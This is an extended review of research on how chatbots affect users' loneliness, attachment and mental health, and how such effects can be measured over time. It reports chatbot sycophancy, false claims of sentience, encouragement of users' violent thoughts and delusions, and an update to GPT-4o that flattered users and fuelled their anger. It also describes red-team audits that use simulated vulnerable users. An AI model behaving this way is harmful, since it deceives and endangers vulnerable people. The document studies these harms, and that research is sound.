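The trial used five steering doses, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the model as released) to +1 (very warm). Written instructions to be friendly give less precise control, and users can persuade a model to abandon them. When simulated users asked for a change of manner midway through a conversation, models with only written instructions shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale. The steered model shifted by less than 0.25 points, even at doses stronger than those in the trial.

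However, the vector also increased sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). As the researchers raised $\lambda$ from −1.5 to +1.5, the model's sycophancy score rose from 36.9% to 88.6%. The trial therefore shows the combined effect of warmth and sycophancy, and it can't separate the two.

The main trial began with 2,028 British adults, who talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomised the dose, whether people discussed emotional topics or British politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people talked to the model in one session and answered questions again about a month later.

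### Wanting more and liking less

After each conversation, participants rated how engaging and likeable the model was, as a measure of liking. Each week, they also rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", as a measure of wanting, the urge to continue. Psychologists separate liking from wanting because people can crave something they no longer enjoy much, as in some addictions.

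In the first session, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Ratings fell by about 0.17 points per session for the warm models and rose by about 0.19 for the cold ones, so slightly more than half of the change came from people getting used to a cold model. Sadness at the end of the week averaged 6 points higher with the warm models. It rose with every model, but faster with the warm ones. People felt less understood by the models over time, so their growing attachment did not seem to come from a deepening relationship.

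Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a dose of +0.5 and were lower at +1, perhaps because people found the warmest model excessive. A trial that compared only the two extremes would have missed that peak. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 released models on the same scale. The median model from 2025 scored about 0.28, so making it somewhat warmer would bring it closer to the dose at which attachment peaked. Developers who train models on ratings of single conversations may do this, because warmth appeals most in the first conversation.

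The evidence for wanting is weaker than the evidence for liking. The rise in sadness came mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose both the chatbot and a paid routine. Pay may explain some of the rise over time, but not the difference between warm and cold models, since all participants were paid.

To check what people said against what they did, the researchers let them spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. After a month, 44% did so. The odds were about twice those after a single session, where the implied rate is about 28%. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long or single-session trial, and the average difference in goodbyes between warm and cold models was not significant.

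Kirk and colleagues also classified each person by whether their ratings of liking and wanting the AI were rising or falling. In 23% of people, wanting rose while liking fell, a pattern they call a signal of dependency formation. That figure alone is not alarming, because wanting rose in 68% of people and liking fell in 41%, so about 28% would show the pattern if the two were unrelated. The comparison between randomised groups is better evidence. The pattern was more common with warm models, by about one extra person in every 23. It was also more common among people who had both a warm model and emotional conversations than among people who had neither, by one extra person in every 11. The label describes the direction of the ratings and doesn't mean that a clinician would find these people dependent.

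None of this had a detectable effect on mental health. Over the month, the difference in emotional health between users of warm and cold models was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month slightly worse off than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people in the single-session trial, the politics group had improved and the emotional-topics group had stayed about the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations may take the place of something more useful rather than harming people directly.

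An average this close to zero rules out substantial harm to the typical adult from using a warm model rather than a cold one for four weeks. It is much weaker evidence against rare, serious harm. If one participant in a hundred had worsened by one standard deviation and nobody else had changed, the average would have fallen by only 0.01 standard deviations.

### Which comes first, loneliness or chatbot use

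Four weeks may be too short. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months, surveying them four times. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people took part at least once and 979 completed all four surveys. In each survey, 26 to 30% said they had used chatbots socially, for example for advice on life decisions or for company.

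A panel study can help show whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. Loneliness may come first if, among people who used chatbots equally in January, the lonelier ones use them more in May. Use may come first if, among people who were equally lonely in January, the heavier users are lonelier in May. Both can be true, in which case each would increase the other.

Folk and Dunn found that pattern with one of their measures, a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt over the previous four months. Isolation predicted more social use of chatbots at the next survey, and more use predicted greater isolation at the survey after that. Their other measure was a broader set of questions about social connection. People who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

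In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn argues that the two measures capture different things. Feeling isolated changes from month to month, while a sense of being connected to others is closer to a stable part of someone's self-image. If four months of heavier chatbot use left someone feeling slightly more cut off, they could easily report more isolation and still believe they have good friends. A measure that hardly changes can still predict one that does, which may be why low connection predicted chatbot use but not the other way round.

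One of the results may also be a fluke. An answer to a single question is noisy, and testing several paths with two measures makes a false positive more likely. Even when an effect is significant on one measure and not on the other, the two effects may not differ significantly. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

Other long-term studies have similar weaknesses. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk with invented characters, and resurveyed 439 of them about a year later. In the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively, used them more for companionship or confided in them more spent less time with others in person. People who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The researchers interpret this as chatbots displacing time with other people.

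The links are weak. The standardised coefficient was −0.17 between intensity of chatbot use and time spent with others, and about 0.14 between time with others and well-being. Multiplying the two shows that, through this path, a rise of one standard deviation in intensity went with a fall of about 0.02 standard deviations in well-being. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for well-being and chatbot use a year earlier, but they measured current use, time with others and final well-being in the same survey. The data therefore also fit the reverse explanation, in which people who become unhappy withdraw from their friends and then talk to chatbots more.

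The most obvious objection to all these findings is that lonely people simply use chatbots more. In the panel, isolation and low connection both predicted later use, which directly supports this objection. PsyPost's *Do chatbots fill a social void?* describes a study in which students tended to start supportive conversations with a chatbot when they felt lonely, were in a bad mood or wanted to confide in someone. Those who used chatbots socially most often did not necessarily become lonelier over time.

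The objection is strong enough to discount any simple correlation between heavy use and loneliness, including the one in the MIT and OpenAI trial. The panel partly addresses it by tracking which came first. But the order doesn't prove cause, because a person sliding into depression may start confiding in a chatbot before they would describe themselves as isolated.

### Trials that gave some people no chatbot

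Randomly assigning who uses a chatbot addresses the objection directly. Guingrich and Graziano, in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to chat with a companion chatbot or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no significant effect on social health or relationships. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that a follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming than the chatbot.

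People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships. The researchers did not randomise how humanlike people found it, so this result, like the findings on heavy use, does not establish cause and effect.

In the other trial, 296 first-year university students spent two weeks texting a student they didn't know, chatting with a chatbot the researchers had designed as a supportive friend, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that only the students who texted another person became less lonely. The chatbot reduced negative mood more than journaling did, but had no greater effect on loneliness.

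The chatbot was harmless and slightly pleasant compared with the journal, but less beneficial than texting another student. However, students have many potential friends nearby, while an isolated elderly person may have no stranger to text.

With fewer than 100 people in each group, both trials could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, and neither lasted longer than three weeks. They are good evidence against large, rapid increases in loneliness. They don't contradict the panel, which suggests a small effect that appears over months.

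Some uses of chatbots have clearer benefits. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which a therapy chatbot significantly reduced symptoms in American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. The control group was on a waiting list, so part of the benefit may have come from the attention and the expectation of getting better. In an experiment by Dunn and colleagues, people who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it than people who used AI for something irrelevant. In both studies people used AI for a particular problem, which may explain why the results are better than for general companionship.

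People have also credited chatbots with much larger benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* includes a study of student users suggesting that companions may be a lifeline for students in acute distress. A student who says that a chatbot prevented a suicide may well be right, but is estimating what would have happened without the chatbot. Relatives who say that a chatbot caused a suicide are making the same kind of estimate.

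### Psychosis and suicide

People with psychosis lose touch with reality, often through delusions, which are beliefs that contrary evidence does not change. Since 2024, news reports and lawsuits have linked chatbots to delusions and to several suicides. No ethics board would let researchers assign people to a chatbot to find out whether it makes them psychotic. Trials on milder outcomes must also guard against such harm. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button that ended the conversation and alerted the researchers, but people pressed it only for technical problems.

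Even if the experiment were ethical, it would need a very large number of participants. Suppose one person in 10,000 develops psychosis in a year, and a chatbot doubles that risk. By Lehr's rule for sample sizes, detecting the increase would require following about 240,000 people in each group for a year. Yet among a billion users, the same increase would mean 100,000 additional cases a year.

Researchers therefore rely on substitutes, each of which observes only part of the path from a chatbot's words to a person's illness.

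#### Simulated vulnerable users

A language model can play someone with a mental illness, which lets researchers test how chatbots respond in dangerous conversations without endangering anybody. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) created 30 simulated user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis and depression, with six aims, such as winning agreement with a harmful belief or getting help with a risky plan. They ran each profile three times with each of nine chatbots from 2024 and 2025, for 810 conversations. Another model scored every reply for risk.

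The chatbots behaved worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania. Newer versions were mostly safer than older ones, except for xAI's Grok. Psychologically healthy simulated users with the same aims got significantly safer replies. Because the researchers controlled the profiles, they could tell that the users' apparent mental health caused this difference.

The researchers checked the automated scores against ratings from 27 clinicians. The scores correlated at 0.49 with a clinician's rating, while two clinicians' ratings of the same reply correlated at 0.41. The automated judge was therefore about as dependable as another clinician, though clinicians don't agree much on what counts as concerning.

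The scores also depend on which models play the user and the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safest model in the test, scored 1.0 out of 10 with Claude models in those roles and 1.9 with GPT-5. Risk rose as conversations went on, but the simulated user had instructions to provoke a failure and could stop once it got one. That stopping rule alone would tend to put the worst replies at the end.

Weilnhammer and colleagues describe the danger as a loop in which a supportive reply strengthens the user's unhealthy belief and the stronger belief draws out another supportive reply. Their simulation in *Lost in Delusion* (2026) can test only the chatbot's half of this loop. They gave 30 simulated people prompts that set how distress would develop over 16 turns, and added a delusional belief for some of the conversations. This design allows a well-controlled test of whether a chatbot notices a delusion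 and which safeguards improve its replies. It cannot show whether a better reply would have calmed anyone, because the researchers had already decided how distressed the user would be.

*AI Psychosis* (2026) uses simulated users based on old Reddit posts to run what it calls "stress tests" of a chatbot. It states that a fall in delusional language in these tests does not show that delusional beliefs would weaken. Poor results reveal a fault worth fixing, but a chatbot that does well may still harm people in ways that a simulated user doesn't reproduce.

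#### Chat logs from people who came to harm

*DelusionEval* (2026) lists six earlier tests of whether chatbots encourage delusions and notes that none used real users' conversations. Moore and colleagues collected such conversations from 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or from their families. Many of the 19 came through a support group, and some had appeared in news stories. The logs contain 391,562 messages, too many for people to read closely, so the researchers used a language model to label them for 28 kinds of behaviour. The model's agreement with the researchers was 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, close to the researchers' 0.61 with one another.

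The users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages had signs of sycophancy. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. Conversations tended to run much longer after a message expressing romantic interest or friendship.

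These logs prove that chatbots said such things to real people who were already in trouble, which simulations can't prove. A single log could refute a developer's claim that its model never encourages violence. But the logs do not show that sycophancy caused the delusions. Moore and colleagues included only people who reported harm, and left out logs without signs of delusion. If chatbots also flatter healthy users in 80% of messages, the figure does not distinguish these 19 people. To find out, researchers would need logs from similar people who used chatbots just as much and stayed well. Even a clear difference between the groups might partly reflect what users had asked for, since users have usually expressed a delusion before the chatbot plays along with it.

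Romantic messages pose the same problem on a smaller scale. They may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to send and receive them. Moore and colleagues say the data fit both explanations.

#### Clinical case reports

Doctors can add information missing from chat logs, such as a patient's medical history, drug use and diagnosis, as three cases published in 2026 show. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradicted medical advice. The doctors attributed the episode itself to drugs.

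*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who came to hospital with delusions of grandeur and hallucinations. Over three months she had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, whose replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever, a racing heart and a week of total insomnia. An infection or lack of sleep can cause confusion and hallucinations on its own, though chatbot use could contribute to the insomnia.

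*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages when doctors diagnosed his first psychotic episode. He began spending most evenings with a chatbot only later, after treatment had started to give disappointing results. This use could not have caused his illness, but it may have helped the illness persist.

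A good case report can show that a chatbot plausibly influenced one patient's delusion, and can sometimes rule it out. The evidence for influence is stronger if the delusion fades when the patient stops using the chatbot and returns when use resumes. Doctors often investigate drug side effects this way. But they usually start other treatment at the same time as the patient stops using the chatbot, and they can hardly ask the patient to resume.

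Larger collections show that such cases are not isolated. Moore and colleagues cite Olsen and colleagues, who reviewed psychiatric case notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) gathers 185 first-hand and second-hand reports, 102 of which the researchers rated as involving delusions. Neither count gives the rate of harm among chatbot users. Millions of people develop mental illness every year, and as chatbot use grows, more of them will have been using a chatbot when they fell ill, whether or not it had any effect.

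Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose a mechanism that fits most of these observations. In this mechanism, which they call provisional, a chatbot's sycophancy and false statements feed the delusional ideas of someone who is already vulnerable and uses it intensively. The simulations support the part about the chatbot's behavior, and the logs show that behavior occurring alongside users' delusional ideas, but no study has yet measured how much chatbot use raises the risk of psychosis.

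Researchers may be able to get closer to that number by randomly assigning people a safeguard instead of exposing them to harm. An ethics board could approve a trial in which people who already use chatbots heavily get either the usual version or one with a new safeguard, such as a prompt to stop after several hours or replies that agree less readily. If the safeguard reduced delusional beliefs, that would be evidence that the behaviour it suppresses had contributed to them. Psychosis would still be too rare to measure in a trial of ordinary size, so researchers would have to measure milder effects, such as lost sleep or how firmly people hold an unusual belief, without knowing how often these lead to illness.

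## How long human studies take

A human study needs time for preparation, exposure, follow-up and analysis. Preparation includes designing the study, piloting it, getting ethics approval and recruiting participants. During exposure, the treatment group uses the AI system. Follow-up is the wait afterwards to see whether an effect lasts. Persuasion trials often need only minutes of exposure, though some researchers contact participants again months later. The biology trial at Active Site had eight weeks of exposure, and a study of chatbots and loneliness may need a year.

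AI can shorten preparation and analysis far more than it can shorten the time people spend in the study. If preparation and analysis take $P$ weeks, exposure and follow-up take $E$ weeks, and AI speeds up everything except $E$ by a factor of $k$, the whole study takes

$$T = \frac{P}{k} + E$$

Suppose that preparation and analysis take 70 weeks and there is no follow-up:

| | 8 weeks of exposure | 52 weeks of exposure |
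|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 78 weeks | 122 weeks |
| Everything but exposure ten times faster | 15 weeks | 59 weeks |
| Everything but exposure instant | 8 weeks | 52 weeks |

A tenfold speed-up makes the shorter study about five times as fast but the longer one only about twice as fast. The 15-week estimate for the shorter study is optimistic, because preparation includes running pilots with participants and waiting for ethics boards to meet. If steps like these take 20 of the 70 weeks and AI can't shorten them, the shorter study takes 33 weeks.

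Recruiting more participants makes an estimate more precise but doesn't by itself shorten the exposure a study needs. If 10,000 people use a chatbot for a week, researchers still learn very little about the effect of using it for a year. A larger sample can help if the effect builds up steadily, because researchers can then detect it while it is still small. Suppose a chatbot's effect on loneliness grows in a straight line to 0.2 standard deviations after 52 weeks. By Lehr's rule, a year-long trial needs 400 people per group. After 13 weeks the effect is only 0.05 standard deviations, and detecting it takes 6,400 people per group. Cutting the time to a quarter takes sixteen times as many people, and researchers still have to assume that the effect keeps growing at the same rate for the other 39 weeks.

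### What the biology trial took

The 70 weeks are a round number, but the biology trial needed a similar amount of preparation. Righetti writes in his account for METR that the trial took a team of four more than a year of dedicated work. It cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. He estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on every new model, but Righetti points out that models overtake experts on most benchmarks within months, so benchmarks and trials are closer in cost per useful year than they appear.

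Righetti thinks finding skilled staff, especially people who are excellent at operations, is a bigger obstacle than finding money. AI could take over some of the work, such as searching hundreds of pages of conversations for bad advice, but other work is physical, such as supplying a laboratory for 153 beginners and collecting their samples. He expects later trials to need less preparation because the team has learned a lot about running them.

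Developers launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. According to Righetti, companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of a model's training and its planned release. An eight-week trial is too long for that gap, even without counting preparation and analysis.

### AI systems that run experiments on people

AI systems have already carried out much of the work in short online experiments. Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the empirical loop*, describe a system that chose research questions about memory and mental imagery, designed a study, prepared its recruitment page, analysed data from 288 people and wrote three papers. It took an average of about 17 hours per paper, not counting data collection:

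| Stage | Average time |
|---|---|
| Finding and checking an idea | 1 hour 59 minutes |
| Designing the study | 17 minutes |
| Setting up recruitment | 30 seconds |
| Analysing the data | 8 hours 32 minutes |
| Making figures and tables | 3 hours 46 minutes |
| Writing the paper | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Evaluation, review and formatting | 35 minutes |

The researchers estimate that people would need weeks to months for the same work. The 30-second figure is misleading, though, because the researchers had supplied tests that were already online. People also obtained the ethics approval and launched the study, and two experimenters monitored messages from participants throughout. The papers contained mistakes, including misdescribed theories and inconsistent participant numbers.

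Computing cost about $114 per paper, while payments to participants came to about $4,500. Having the system write another paper was therefore much cheaper than recruiting more people. The system calculated that the third paper needed 566 participants, but all three papers used the data from the original 288.

Other systems also use each experiment's results to design the next. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes one that ran ten online studies with 250 people over five cycles. It designed experiments for which two theories of decision-making predicted different choices, collected people's choices and revised the weaker theory. Researchers set the task, the range of possible experiments and the starting theories. The final theories predicted choices better than the starting ones,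 and a preregistered study with new participants confirmed a new prediction.

*Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that recruits participants through Prolific's software interface. The system found models that outperform the leading theories of how people judge whether a series of coin flips looks random. Although the tasks are short, the researchers call collecting new data "a major bottleneck".

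Studies that use short online tasks can take very little time. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) recruited 420 people in a single day and another 420 three days later. Sessions in the experiments by Jagadish and colleagues lasted about six to eight minutes, so their system could complete five cycles quickly. Five cycles with eight weeks of exposure each would take at least 40 weeks, and five with a year of exposure each would take five years.

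Mistakes also take longer to correct when a study requires long exposure. In one experiment by Prystawski and colleagues, a faulty template showed the questions in a fixed order instead of a random one. Researchers can repeat a six-minute task the next day, but a similar fault in a year-long trial could add another year.

Experiments in which people talk with AI systems need more software than questionnaires do, and new platforms reduce the work of building it. In *Deliberate Lab*, Qian, Tsai and Behr (2025) report that 88 experimenters used their free platform to run studies with 9,195 participants in 12 months. *Pairit* (2026) describes a platform that lets researchers reuse one another's experiments by sharing a configuration file. Its developers note that wider use still depends on ethics review, recruitment and access to models.

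### Trials on a regular schedule

Since a trial can't fit between training and release, Righetti proposes running trials on a separate schedule, perhaps twice a year. Developers would keep testing every new model on benchmarks, and each trial would check whether those benchmarks still predict what people can do. One trial could include several developers' models. Adding a model costs little once the participants are there, but measuring its separate effect would take another group of participants.

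If an eight-week trial starts every 26 weeks, the next trial starts an average of 13 weeks after a new model is released. Results are ready an average of 21 weeks after release and at most 34, plus time for analysis, and people are already using the model during that period.

Righetti therefore limits the proposal to releases that developers can meaningfully reverse. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards if a trial finds more uplift than expected. It can't do that with a model whose weights people have already downloaded. Even when a release is reversible, the risk in the meantime has to be tolerable, which depends on how likely misuse is and how much damage it could do. Righetti also wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, because filters against weapons requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop.

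He suggests a continuous trial for when decision-makers need constant evidence, with new participants recruited as new models come out. Staggering the cohorts this way would remove most of the 13-week wait, but each participant would still need eight weeks.

Suppose the laboratory has room for 160 people at a time, about as many as took part in the original trial. Twenty could start each week, ten with AI and ten without. Results would arrive every week after the eighth, but each week's twenty people would be too few to show much. Detecting a doubling of the control group's completion rate takes about 320 people per group, who would take 32 weeks to recruit. Developers would probably release several new models in that time, so the result would be an average over them. Researchers could get a precise result for one model by recruiting 80 people a week for eight weeks, but they would need room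 for 640 people at once.

If researchers started a new cohort every month to study the effects of a year of use, they would eventually get results every month. But each result would be about chatbots that people began using a year earlier, and developers may have updated those chatbots several times since. Developers couldn't learn from it how a year with the newest version would affect people.

### Predicting late effects from early ones

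Researchers can sometimes avoid a long wait by measuring a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that predicts a later one. Cancer researchers, for example, use the size of a tumour as a surrogate for survival. The standard condition for a valid surrogate is Prentice's criterion, from 1989:

$$Y \perp W \mid S, X$$

Here $Y$ is the late outcome, $W$ is whether the person received the treatment, $S$ is the surrogate, and $X$ is what researchers knew about the person beforehand. The formula means that once researchers know $S$ and $X$, knowing who received the treatment gives them no more information about $Y$. In practice, the surrogate has to capture every route by which the treatment affects the late outcome.

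A single measurement seldom does that. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several early measurements into one prediction of the late outcome, which they call the surrogate index. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, break the method into three steps:

1. In a separate group of people whom researchers have followed for a long time, estimate how the early measurements predict the late outcome.
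2. Use that relationship to predict each trial participant's late outcome from their early measurements.
3. Compare the average predictions for the treatment and control groups.

Suppose researchers follow a group of adults for a year and find that each extra point of loneliness at week 4 predicts 0.5 extra points at the end of the year, and that each hour less per week spent with friends predicts another 0.3 points. If a four-week trial finds that a chatbot raises loneliness by 1 point and cuts time with friends by 2 hours a week, the predicted increase in loneliness after a year is 0.5 + 0.6, or 1.1 points.

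The method needs three assumptions. The groups in the trial must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. The early measurements must satisfy Prentice's criterion. And the relationship between early and late outcomes must be the same in the trial as in the group that researchers followed for longer.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme at four sites in California. They set aside the late outcomes from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using data from the other three. Employment records from the first six quarters were enough to estimate the effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the full data. They were smaller because the prediction leaves out much of the random variation in people's later lives.

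Bernard and colleagues tested the method more broadly, on nine long trials of programmes such as cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy in poorer countries, with less favourable results. It underestimated positive effects by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, probably in part because the early measurements missed some of the ways the programmes affected the late outcome. They suggest treating the estimate as a reasonable lower bound. If the same bias applied to psychological harm, a surrogate could help show that a chatbot is harmful but would be much worse at showing that it is safe, because a real harm of 0.05 standard deviations would look like none.

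### When early and late effects diverge

Online platforms have the most experience with this problem, because they care about keeping users for years but usually test changes for a few weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The experts agreed that early and late effects usually point in the same direction. At Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests. The experts also found that the simplest surrogate, an early measurement of the same outcome, is often hard to improve on.

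*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) concludes that running more tests can be more valuable than measuring long-term effects directly. That makes sense for a company that makes many small decisions, where a few mistakes do little harm. The argument is weaker when one mistake could expose millions of people to a harmful chatbot.

The exceptions are also worrying, because several involve features that attract people at first and put them off later. Facebook switched off some of its quality filters, including one for clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube made "trashy" videos less prominent. Viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group. A flattering chatbot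 could plausibly follow the same pattern as clickbait. In the month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots, people came to like the warm ones less but wanted more strongly to continue, so liking in the first session would have been a poor surrogate for attachment.

An effect can also change greatly in size without changing direction. When the music service Pandora varied the number of advertisements, some effects were more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

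Hidden differences between people can also make a surrogate fail. Someone with more free time may use an app more this week and also keep using it next year. Extra use this week then appears to increase next year's use more than it does. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this can lead to a "surrogate paradox", in which a change increases early use but reduces long-term use.

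Chatbots are a further difficulty because people keep using them. A training course's later effects may all come through what people had gained by the end of the course, but a chatbot used every day can keep affecting people after the last early measurement, which violates Prentice's criterion. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) partly addresses this by using each period's measurements to predict the next period's.

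Researchers also can't test Prentice's criterion without late outcomes for people in a trial, which are the data that the surrogate was supposed to replace. The same problem arises with simulated participants, but a surrogate has the advantage of starting from the responses of real people who used the system.

One long trial can also support many short ones. Athey and colleagues propose a library of surrogates, early measurements that have correctly predicted late outcomes in several studies. For chatbots, researchers could run a few year-long trials, find out which four-week measurements predicted the results, and use those to test later versions. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "no substitute" for a good long-term experiment. They think even a few are valuable for checking a surrogate, but warn that surrogates work best for changes similar to those already tested and can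 go out of date. A surrogate can also fail if a company starts designing its product to improve that measurement.

### Natural experiments and higher doses

Natural experiments can avoid the wait when the exposure has already happened. Companies often release products in stages, and one practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that researchers could make more use of this. If a company released a chatbot in one region four weeks before another for purely technical reasons, researchers can use the second region as a control group. But the second region stops being a control group once it gets the chatbot, so the comparison can show the effect of at most four weeks' use. To measure the effect of a year's use, the company would have to keep the chatbot from some people for a year. Researchers studying a new model would still have to wait for people to get access to it and use it.

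Some trials could finish sooner if participants worked more hours each day. The biology trial's sessions totaled 156 hours, which could have fitted into about four weeks of eight-hour days instead of eight weeks. The saving would probably be smaller in practice, because cells take days to grow however long people stay in the laboratory, and tired beginners may learn less per hour.

It is much less clear that a higher dose can replace time when the effects are psychological. In the trial of warm and cold chatbots, participants could have fitted all 20 short conversations into an afternoon, but that is too little time to form a habit or lose touch with friends. Making the chatbot warmer would not necessarily produce the effects sooner, because attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth. To find out whether a week of intense exposure can replace a year of milder exposure, researchers would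 have to run both and compare them, so the first such study would take a year.

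## Product tests on live users and consented safety studies

A company with a popular chatbot can study how people respond to it without recruiting anyone. In a live-user experiment, or A/B test, the company randomly assigns each account a version of the product, usually without telling the user, and compares what users of each version do. In a consented study, participants agree to that particular study, as they did in the month-long ChatGPT trial by MIT and OpenAI.

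Both methods can assign people at random, so both can show what caused a difference. They differ in most other ways:

| | Live-user experiment | Consented study |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Existing users, doing whatever they came to do | Volunteers, usually paid |
| What they agreed to | General terms of service | This study in particular |
| Who reviews the plan | Company staff | Normally an ethics board |
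| People per group | Thousands to millions | Tens to thousands |
| Time before exposure starts | Often days, once the new version is ready | Weeks to more than a year |
| Outcomes | Mostly use and ratings | Whatever the researchers ask about |
| Who sees the results | The company | Anyone, if the researchers publish |

The trial's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), describes getting approval from an ethics board, running a pilot with about 100 people, and paying participants $100 to finish. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the month. A product test avoids most of this work. It also observes people who are using the chatbot for their own reasons, while many participants in the trial had to discuss assigned topics in an assigned voice. Phang and colleagues expect this reduced emotional use, because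 most such use is voluntary.

### What scale buys

Suppose a new version of a chatbot raises the share of users who suffer some harm from 0.1% to 0.2%. For a rare yes-or-no outcome, the variance is almost equal to the rate itself, so it averages about 0.0015 across the two groups. Lehr's rule then gives the number of people needed in each group:

$$n = \frac{16 \times 0.0015}{0.001^2} = 24{,}000$$

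Detecting a doubling in the rate of a rare harm from $p$ to $2p$ takes about $24/p$ people per group. With groups of that size, researchers would expect about 24 cases in one group and 48 in the other, however rare the harm is.

ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users in early 2025, so 48,000 people would have been about one user in 8,300. A consented study that paid each of them $100 would cost $4.8 million in payments alone. If the same share of people dropped out as in the MIT and OpenAI trial, researchers would have to recruit about 124,000 to end up with 48,000.

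A test on a large product can also detect much smaller increases. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.11% requires about 1.7 million people per group, which is far more than any study could realistically recruit but less than 1% of 400 million users. An increase that small would harm another 40,000 of those users.

Testing more people can also make up for imprecise measurement. If a company uses software that finds every real case of harm but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, most flags will be false alarms. The test will then need about 185,000 people per group instead of 24,000, but a large product has enough users for that.

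However, a larger sample does not correct bias. If the new version makes people talk more emotionally, the software might wrongly flag 1.1% of unharmed users instead of 1%. The share of flagged users would then rise by about 0.1 percentage points even if nobody was worse off, as much as if the harm had doubled. Testing more users would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer, as adding more simulated respondents does.

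### What companies measure by default

A company's servers already record how many messages people send, how often they return and which replies they rate, so a product test can measure these things with almost no extra effort. Measuring harm takes deliberate work. To find out whether people are becoming lonelier, the company has to ask them more than once. To measure false beliefs, it has to know what is true, what users believed before and what they believe now. Heavy use could mean that a chatbot is helpful or that someone can't stop using it, and usage data alone can't show which.

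Some harms improve the usual metrics. People who become dependent on a chatbot send more messages, and people who believe a false answer have no reason to give it a thumbs-down. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They found that users gave higher ratings to conversations that might distort their beliefs or values, or lead them to act against their values.

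In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well in its product test but made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), before release the company ran automated tests, checked safety, and asked experienced staff to try the model, then gave it to a small number of users. In this last test, it compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how they used the model.

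The automated tests generally looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at this stage. It gave the good test results and user feedback more weight than the expert testers' impressions.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

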